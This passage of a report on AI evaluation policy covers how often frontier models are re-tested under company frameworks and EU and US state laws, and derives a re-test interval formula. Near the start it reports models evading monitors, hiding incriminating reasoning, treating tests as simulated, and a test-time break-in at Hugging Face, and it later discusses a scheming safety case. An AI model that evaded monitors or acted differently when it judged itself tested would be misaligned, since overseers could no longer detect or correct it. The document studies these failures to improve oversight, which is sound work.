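One answer to these problems is to rely on more than a few scripted tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans for regular alignment assessments that combine broad audits with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If a model's tendency is stable, findings from many kinds of situations should also hold in new ones.

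Some of Anthropic's results support this. The biased reasoning seen in the Mythos 5 incident had become less common in the newest models before the company began tracking it closely. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Training aimed at other things had apparently reduced the bias.

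The audits before Mythos 5's release had also found a weak warning sign. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with early tasks that reward a model for accepting failure and one without. The version without those tasks did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. Like some testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off, the evidence looked too weak to act on.

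Broad audits still cover only what testers think of and have time to try. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. OpenAI widened its sample by running GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 real internal coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This result is better evidence about coding at OpenAI than a few invented scenarios would be, though OpenAI cautions that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show in general.

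Interpretability can detect changes that don't show in a model's behaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, measurements of the reasoning model's internal activity changed steadily as the harmful share of its training grew, while its answers stayed the same. But these methods require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack, and the measurements are hard to interpret. When Anthropic investigated the incidents, it trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than interpretability results, which gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

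Monitoring real use has the advantage of recording the conduct that tests try to predict, but a monitor can miss that conduct. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In another incident, the monitor raised an alarm only because the monitored model had written about the harm it was causing.

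Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built them recently, with this kind of breakout in mind. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

Monitoring reveals a problem faster when more people see it. Sycophancy in ChatGPT became obvious within three days because ordinary users ran into it. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. That is substantial evidence about what its models had done up to then, but the next update or a new kind of job could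 change their behaviour, so monitoring has to continue.

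## When developers and regulators require evaluations to be repeated

Monitoring can only show what a model has already done, so developers also have to repeat their tests before something goes wrong. American law sets dates for revalidating some criminal justice tools. Rules for AI models use dates too, but an increase in computing power or capability, a release, or an incident can also trigger a new evaluation.

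Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on severe risks from their own models. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Some of the rules below use "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

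| What starts it | Whose rule | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Anthropic, July 2026 | Publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" |
| | EU Code | Reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
| | California | Review its framework at least once a year, and send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
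| | Illinois | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Computing power | OpenAI, 2023 | Re-run evaluations when effective compute more than doubles |
| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Re-run them after a sixfold increase, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| | Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Consider a full assessment due at "4x or more in Effective Compute", or after six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation |
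| Capability | Anthropic, July 2026 | Analyse a newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed |
| A release or a change | California | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| | OpenAI, 2026 | Review a model before staff use it and again before release |
| | EU Code | Finish a new assessment before releasing a change that undermines the old one |
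| An incident | EU Code | Update the model's report if the incident undermines it |
| | California and New York | Report the incident within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |

Most of these rules apply when a model is new or altered. Few require developers to retest an old model when people find better ways to use it. The two state rules on incidents require a report to the authorities, not a new evaluation.

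### Anthropic moves from three months to six

Anthropic's policy is the best documented case, because the company has kept a public record of what it changed and why. The first version, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance a year later, the most recent round had finished three days after the three-month deadline, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

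The company said the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation, which produced better results. It then doubled the interval from three months to six. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had led teams to run evaluations often at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods.

The same review contains evidence for Anthropic's reason, although relaxing a deadline after missing it invites suspicion. Some of the evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, hurried tests tend to underestimate a model, and repeating them every three months doesn't correct the error. A team can also do only so much testing. The later policy allowed about a month for a full round. If a round takes that long, formal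 testing takes up a third of the year at three-month intervals and a sixth at six-month intervals.

The second admission in the review matters more for calculating a testing interval. The 2023 policy required a buffer, so that a model would count as close to dangerous when its effective compute reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. Tests were due after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that only just passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

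A buffer of six times the effective compute works only if testers know what a model with that much more compute could do. Anthropic wrote that its "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". In one area of risk, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered this acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

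The second version of the policy, in force from October 2024, therefore dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic instead ran a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model met that standard if its effective compute had increased fourfold or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The company counted those improvements in calendar time because it could not measure their effect. The check also applied to existing models, so it could identify a model whose weights had not changed but which people had learned to use more effectively.

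If the model passed that mark, a full assessment followed. Testers had to show that they couldn't get dangerous results from it even with a realistic attacker's resources. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place. This is a sensible way to handle a thin safety margin, although it depended on the same uncertain forecasts.

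### Risk Reports and the analyses between them

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July 2026, has no compute trigger for evaluations. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and some that only its staff use, and describes the evaluation results, the protections in place and the remaining risk.

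The evidence in a Risk Report may be a month old at publication, because the report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic introduced this allowance in July so that its staff wouldn't have to add very recent changes at short notice. If the next report comes six months later, readers will be relying on information up to about seven months old just before it appears. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizons of the best models nearly quadruple in seven months.

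Anthropic publishes two kinds of analysis meant to fill that gap. It publishes the first when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It publishes the second within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must then review whether its decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

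The policy gives no number for what counts as "significantly", so applying it requires judgement. The fourfold rule had a number, though Anthropic described the measurement behind it as an open research question. Anthropic's experience suggests that such judgements are also becoming less reliable. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid depending on those assessments alone, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

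A Risk Report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require those results to be new. Anthropic could list a year-old result for an older model and explain why it still holds. If that model was close to a threshold, readers would need to know when it was tested and with what token budget.

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of the conclusions only if a report has important passages redacted and covers a model that has reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one at other times.

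### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first policy required repeat evaluations after a smaller increase in compute than the other two companies' policies did. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI rules, dates the policy to December 2023 and describes how it limited development and release according to a model's level of risk. OpenAI committed to running its evaluations as often as necessary to catch any real change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

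The 2025 version replaced the doubling with a judgement about whether the old assessment still applies. It covers new frontier models and changes such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or publishing its weights. The OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of concern. At the "High" level, the company must reduce the risks before release. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards even during development, so testing only at release would be too late.

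GPT-6 Astra shows how the capability trigger can work. OpenAI first judged that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI moved the decision earlier still. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that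 standard an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in the other two fields.

By November OpenAI had turned part of this into a procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before release, so a rule that covers only releases could not have prevented it. But a released model has no further stage to reach, so some other rule has to require any new evaluation.

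Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its May 2024 framework set a goal of repeating evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The versions published in 2025 call for regular testing but don't give those figures. Instead, the company sets an alert threshold for its tests, low enough to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the tests are next run. This threshold works like Anthropic's buffer, and setting it requires the same prediction of how fast the model's successors will improve.

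All three companies thus began with a multiple of effective compute and later gave it up.

### What a compute trigger measures

If a developer finds an algorithm that makes a model as good as one trained with four times as much computing, effective compute rises fourfold, even though the amount of computing hasn't changed. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. The time in years until a compute trigger is reached is the logarithm of the trigger divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The last column shows the result if the developer counts only computing power.

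| Trigger | Effective compute grows 9x a year | Computing power alone grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 7.6 months | 15.1 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 19.6 months |

In this example, ignoring algorithms doubles the time between tests. If algorithms account for more than half of the progress, the delay is longer.

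In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models have improved. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. Researchers still need computing power to find better algorithms, but these figures suggest that the amount used in one training run is no longer a good guide to what the finished model can do.

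Effective compute was meant to solve this problem, but it does so only partly, because Anthropic defined it by the performance of a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. The proposal Kaplan was replying to has a similar weakness. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly such a model predicts text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

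Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, so small differences in the scores may mean little. A developer who repeated evaluations only after pretraining improved would not have retested between 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's second trigger, six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation, covered this case, but only because it is based on elapsed time.

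Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could make matters worse by pushing developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own risks to alignment. Anthropic would rather give independent evaluators access to the company's internal processes. It would also combine tests of what the finished model can do with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These criteria are closer to the actual dangers but much harder to measure, and a company that wanted to avoid a new evaluation could dispute each one.

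### Thresholds that decide which models count

Laws also use computing power to decide which models have to be evaluated at all. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that its compute figures include reinforcement learning. Many of this year's Claude models therefore appear to fall below California's threshold, though a reply to the post notes that the largest ones could still exceed it.

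Anthropic has drawn the same conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to cover more Claude models and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

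David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help rich ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later makes that comparison less persuasive, at least for Claude. The concern about small companies is reasonable, but a legislature can address it by exempting companies with low revenue. California already limits its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

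A lower threshold would also go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring a state agency to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions. Computing power is still useful as a trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they can prepare new tests when they plan a large run. A small run doesn't give them a good reason to skip those tests.

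### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code comes closest to listing the ways a result can go out of date. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, which can be automatic, at trigger points they choose. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the computing budget in use, or the tools a model has.

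Measure 7.6 then sets out when a company has to update its Model Report, the document that explains to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The general test is whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code gives four kinds of example:

- The model's capabilities have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use.
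- People are using the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the old evaluations, or evaluation methods have become much better.

The last of these covers a case that most company policies leave out. If researchers get much better performance from a model by giving it a larger token budget, as they did with GPT-5.3 Codex, a signatory may have to reopen its report even though it hasn't changed the model. When the signatory causes the change, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time, which leaves plenty of room for delay.

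A company also needs to update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It doesn't need to update a report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last one, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process.

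The third exception applies only if a company knows the reference model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The model being assessed must score at most negligibly higher on light benchmarks and must not raise any new kind of risk. This is a stricter version of the shortcut that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and it addresses one of that shortcut's main flaws. If the reference model is no longer considered safe, the company has six months to find another or give up the exception, which is a long time to rely on a failed comparison. Saturated benchmarks are another weakness, because they will make the two models look equally safe.

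### The American state laws

SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including what would lead the company to update the framework and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve such documents, notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. Breaking a promise such as Anthropic's three to six months could therefore lead to a penalty if the company includes it in that framework, but this risk also gives companies a reason to promise less.

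The release rule has the same gap. It requires a developer to publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The developer has to decide whether an update is substantial, which can be hard to tell before release, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

The quarterly summaries cover models that only the company's staff use, which a rule about releases would miss. The summaries go to the state, not the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both California's law and the EU's, applies to released models and, in some cases where a model might get around human oversight, to internal ones.

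California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A report can lead to a new evaluation if the authorities or the company decide that the old result may no longer hold, but neither state's reporting rule requires one. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits are due in 2028, when today's models will probably have had several successors.

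### How long testers get

A required evaluation may still be poor if testers don't have time to do it properly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed about six months for testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but was giving some testers of a newer model less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The outside testers who spoke to Axios in 2026 described the same trend toward shorter testing.

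These accounts come from people who want more time, and they don't prove that any particular result was wrong. Automated tests have also become faster, so testers may cover more in a week in 2026 than they did in 2023. But some work is hard to speed up, such as finding out which tools and prompts suit a new model and running long tasks with large token budgets. Anthropic said its three extra days improved its results, even though the testers were employees who already knew its models.

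Shorter tests also go out of date sooner. If a team spends two days trying to get a model to break into a simulated network and fails, the result only shows that two days of effort weren't enough, and attackers may put in more than that within a week of the release. A developer can let the testers continue after release, but the public will already be using the model.

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The protocols provide for discussions with employees and for publishing the findings. Assessors already inside the company could start before a model is finished and wouldn't have to fit all their work into the last days before a launch. Whether they get more time will depend on what OpenAI shows them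 and how early.

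## How to set a re-test interval, and how far the comparison with criminal justice holds

Developers and legislators have chosen intervals of three months, six months or a year, mostly without publishing a calculation behind the number. The history of risk instruments suggests how to get one. The argument has three premises:

1. A prediction decays when the conditions behind it change.
2. The conditions around AI models change faster than those around offenders.
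3. Researchers can estimate how fast the decay happens.

If all three claims are true, developers should repeat AI evaluations more often when the results go stale faster. There are good objections to each claim.

### Results that last

Some results never go out of date. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that when a model completes a task, testers know for certain it can do at least that much. Parts of a risk instrument can also last when conditions change. Static-99 still ranks men by risk about as well as it did in 1999, although the reoffending rate for a given score has halved.

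But it does spoil the parts people rely on most. A court that detains people above a certain risk needs to know the rate, and a developer who wants to release a model needs evidence that the model *can't* do something. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can fully establish this, because nobody knows whether the testers brought out everything the model could do. In one test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. A later project gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws when allowed one attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5% figure was accurate for the first setup, but it greatly understated what an attacker could do with the model.

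### Comparing the speeds

The time horizons of AI models are growing about tenfold a year, while the odds of reoffending at a given Static-99R score fell by about 4% a year. These figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which field changes faster. A task ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous. Court conditions can also change overnight, for example after a bail reform, whereas a released model's weights stay the same.

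A fairer comparison is how long it takes before a decision based on the assessment should change. The lowest Static-99 score at which a man was more likely than not to reoffend rose from 6 to 8 over two decades. If the best AI model is at a quarter of the level that experts judge dangerous, its successors will reach that level in about seven months at the current pace, and the developer will need stronger protections by then.

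By this measure, AI does change faster, at least for the newest models. That isn't true of an old model such as the first GPT-4, which is so far from most of the levels considered dangerous that a test result could stay valid for years.

### Whether anyone can estimate the decay

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, unlike temperature, where each degree is the same size. On this view, a small rise in a benchmark score could reflect a huge improvement or almost none. Scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, it isn't clear what a "fourfold margin" means.

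The objection is a good one against claims about capability in general, but setting a re-test interval only requires predicting when new models will reach a particular score, and changing the scale doesn't change that date. If METR reported the square root of every time horizon, for example, a fourfold margin would become twofold, but the score would take twice as long to double, so the forecast would be the same. The forecast does depend on the trend continuing between today's score and the dangerous one. Fithian's finding that AI models pass through some stretches of the scale much more easily than others is a reason to doubt that it will.

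Forecasters also lack a good track record. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluators could earn confidence by making accurate forecasts, but had no record of doing so. They add that there may be too few generations of models to build one before models become dangerous.

Forecasts made since then have had mixed results. Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, which was already above the long-run trend of a little under 20. Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models had passed 24 hours by November, though on a new and harder set of tasks. But Cotra had also given a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, so the forecast's range was wide enough to allow for this.

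Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not begun by November.

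Researchers can roughly estimate how fast a result will go stale over the next few months, as long as they update the estimate at every test. They can use that estimate to set a re-test interval of a few months, but not to promise that a result will last three years.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between the two fields is that researchers checking the federal prison tool could count thousands of men who reoffended, while AI evaluators have no comparable count of catastrophes. Suppose 100 frontier models had each been in use for a year without causing one. Even if the models were independent, this would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above about 3% per model. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so the evidence would be even weaker.

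There are also far fewer models than defendants. A court can look up what happened to 1,200 people with the same score, but a developer has no group of 1,200 similar models. Each model also runs as a huge number of copies, and a developer's misjudgement applies to all of them, whereas a court's misjudgement of a defendant concerns one person.

The errors also tend to go in opposite directions. Chicago's old models overpredicted arrests because they were not updated as crime and policing changed. An old AI result is more likely to understate the danger, because new models are stronger and people find better ways to use existing ones. Neither pattern is certain, but the likely direction affects who is harmed by a late re-test. An outdated risk score may keep someone in jail who would have come to court, while an outdated AI result exposes the public to a risk nobody has prepared for.

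Finally, defendants rarely study the instrument, and studying it wouldn't help much, since their convictions are already on file. Developers, however, train models on material that can closely resemble the tests, and they want models to have some of the abilities the tests look for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument relied on tests in which the model showed too little stealth and awareness of its own situation to do so. But that awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, also make a model more useful. The developer is therefore working to add abilities whose absence made the model seem safe, whereas no criminal justice agency is trying to make defendants more likely to reoffend.

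### The lessons that survive

Three lessons from risk instruments don't depend on counting outcomes, so AI evaluators can use them.

Evaluators can separately track the three parts that go out of date (the result for one model, the test suite, and the inference from score to risk), because each needs a different fix.

Another is to put a date on the norms. Evaluators of sex offenders can tell a 2016 rate from a 2021 rate because the tables carry dates. Similarly, the version number in the title of METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lets readers identify which set of tasks produced a horizon. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many of their approaches to developers' safety arguments don't specify how recent the evidence has to be.

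It also helps to set the date, budget and staff for the next test before relying on the current one, because a developer that does so is less likely to put the test off when a product launch is close. New York City kept one pretrial tool for 16 years, although the city had more than enough cases to check it.

The central lesson from criminal justice, to compare predicted rates with observed rates, mostly doesn't carry over to AI evaluations. Evaluators can make this comparison for minor misbehaviour that monitors count in ordinary use, but not for catastrophes, so there they have to estimate how long a result will stay valid from the speed of AI progress.

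### The formula

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that developers set their safety buffers as either a multiple of effective compute or a number of months.

A doubling time can convert one kind of buffer into the other. Let *M* be the safety margin, meaning the dangerous level divided by the best model's level at the last test. Let *D* be the number of months it takes the best models' level to double. New models then reach the dangerous level after log₂(*M*) doublings, or *D* × log₂(*M*) months. The developer needs some of that time to run the next test and act on it. If this takes *L* months, then:

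re-test interval = *D* × log₂(*M*) − *L*

For example, suppose experts judge a time horizon of 40 hours to be dangerous and the best model's is 10 hours. The margin is a factor of 4, or two doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, new models reach 40 hours after 7.2 months. If testing and acting take three months, the next test has to start within 4.2 months. With a doubling time of seven months, close to the rate before 2024, the interval would be 11 months.

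| Safety margin | Interval if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Interval if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None: already too late | 1.1 months |
| 2 | 0.6 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 4.2 months | 11 months |
| 8 | 7.8 months | 18 months |
| 16 | 11.4 months | 25 months |

Each doubling of the margin adds only one doubling time to the interval. In the first row, new models would reach the dangerous level in 2.1 months, but the developer needs three months to test and act. It would have to strengthen its protections now, or delay stronger models, without waiting for another test.

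A developer with a fixed schedule can use the formula in reverse to find the margin it needs. In six months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or 3.2. A developer that began with a fourfold margin would have a margin of only 1.26 at its next test, and new models would reach the dangerous level 1.2 months later. To have three months left at that test, it would have to begin with a margin of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7. If it tested yearly, it would need a margin of about 18 to have the same three months left.

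### The time needed to test and act

These examples assume three months, but the real figure could be much higher. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that some outside evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week and others get more than 20 working days.

Reviewing the argument built on the results takes longer. Barrett and colleagues' review took six people about one day a week for three months, and that covered only one round, with no reply from the developer or follow-up review. The developer may then have to improve its security or retrain the model. If testing took one month, review three and new protections two, *L* would be six months. A fourfold margin at the faster rate would then allow an interval of only 1.2 months. The developer could shorten *L* by doing some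 of the work in parallel, such as building the protections before it knows whether it will need them.

Rushing the test is a worse way to save time, because a hurried test, like some in Anthropic's old three-month cycle, tends to miss abilities. Those misses would lead the formula to give a longer interval.

### Errors in the margin and in the rate

The margin is a less reliable input than the doubling time. A 10% error in the doubling time changes the 4.2-month interval by only about three weeks, and ErnestScribbler found no shift that large in any version of the analysis.

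The horizons could be off by much more. METR uses only people's successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes them. When ErnestScribbler also considered the failed attempts, models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. If the dangerous level stayed at 40 hours, this would cut a margin of 4 times to between 2.7 and 3.1 times, and the interval to between 2.2 and 2.9 months. A systematic error in the human times could remove the interval, since it might raise horizons by a factor of 2.3.

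These errors matter less if experts define the dangerous level using the same tests. If they define it as "as capable as a model that completes these ten tasks", an error in the human times affects both sides of the comparison. But if they start from a real attack that would take a professional 40 hours, the error affects only one side, so nothing offsets it.

A developer whose tests are all saturated doesn't know its margin, so it has nothing to put into the formula and can't justify any re-test interval. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that the large developers justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below some limit, and that few remaining tests are hard enough to show this. It suggests using unsolved research problems, which are harder to run out of. But when a model fails on an unsolved problem, it is hard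 to tell how far the model is from a particular danger.

The formula also assumes that capability grows smoothly, but it jumps with each new model. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated time horizon about 2.4 times as long. A jump of that size would cut a fourfold margin to 1.7-fold, which would last less than three months at the faster doubling rate. A developer that waited for the scheduled date would start re-testing too late, so it also has to test each new frontier model.

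### A model whose weights stay the same

The doubling time describes improvement from one model to the next, so the formula applies to a developer's successor models or to the best models available, but not to a single released model, whose weights don't change.

For a fixed model, *D* would have to be the time better elicitation takes to double what people can get from the same weights. If that took a year (an invented figure), a fourfold margin would last two years, and the next test would be due after 21 months.

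Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for this rate. The examples in this and earlier sections, such as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71%, are single jumps, which don't give a yearly rate. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) shows how researchers could begin to separate the two kinds of improvement. It makes one forecast for models with basic tools and prompts and another for models with optimised ones. The gap between the forecasts is a rough allowance for what better elicitation could add. Evaluators could cheaply find the missing rate by re-running the same few old models with each new set of tools and measuring how the gap changes from year to year.

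Any such figure would need a wide margin for error. According to the Google DeepMind paper, there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no natural stopping point. Elicitation can also improve suddenly when someone publishes a new technique.

### Dates or trigger points

If a re-test is due on a set date, outsiders can check whether the report appeared on time, and the deadline applies even if nobody has noticed a change. But a date based on last year's rate of progress will be too late if progress speeds up.

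A trigger point based on capability growth adapts to the actual rate of progress. With a fourfold margin, a 3.6-month doubling time and three months to test and act, capability grows by a factor of about 2.2 in the 4.2-month interval. A developer could start a new evaluation whenever the best score has risen by that factor, instead of on a fixed date. If progress doubled in speed, the trigger would come after 2.1 months. The developer would still have too little time to test and act, because capability would keep growing at the faster rate, but would be better off than one who waited the full 4.2 months.

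However, somebody has to notice that the trigger has been reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google DeepMind's policy a score of 10% for evaluation frequency. In the policy, Google DeepMind mentions a safety buffer without giving its size, and promises new evaluations when a model has "meaningful new capabilities". The problem, according to the study, is that a jump in capabilities may be too large for the protections in place by the time a developer notices it.

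A developer can also influence the number that a trigger depends on. Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that would make the next model wait for progress in safety research rather than for a set date. But according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, a company could change its loss figure by choosing how it arranges training or formats the test.

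Neither method helps if there is no warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a schedule of tests can fail. The tests may be too far apart, so that a model goes from showing the first warning signs to having the dangerous ability between one test and the next. More frequent testing fixes this. Or the warning signs and the dangerous ability may appear together, perhaps because the same underlying improvement causes both. Then even a well-timed test comes too late for a model already in use, so the developer has to test before giving the model access to anything important.

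The best rule is therefore to re-test on a calculated date or when a trigger occurs, whichever comes first. Automatic tests that take little effort to run can detect the trigger, and the date limits how long a stale result stays in use if they miss it.

### Frequent tests can still miss the danger

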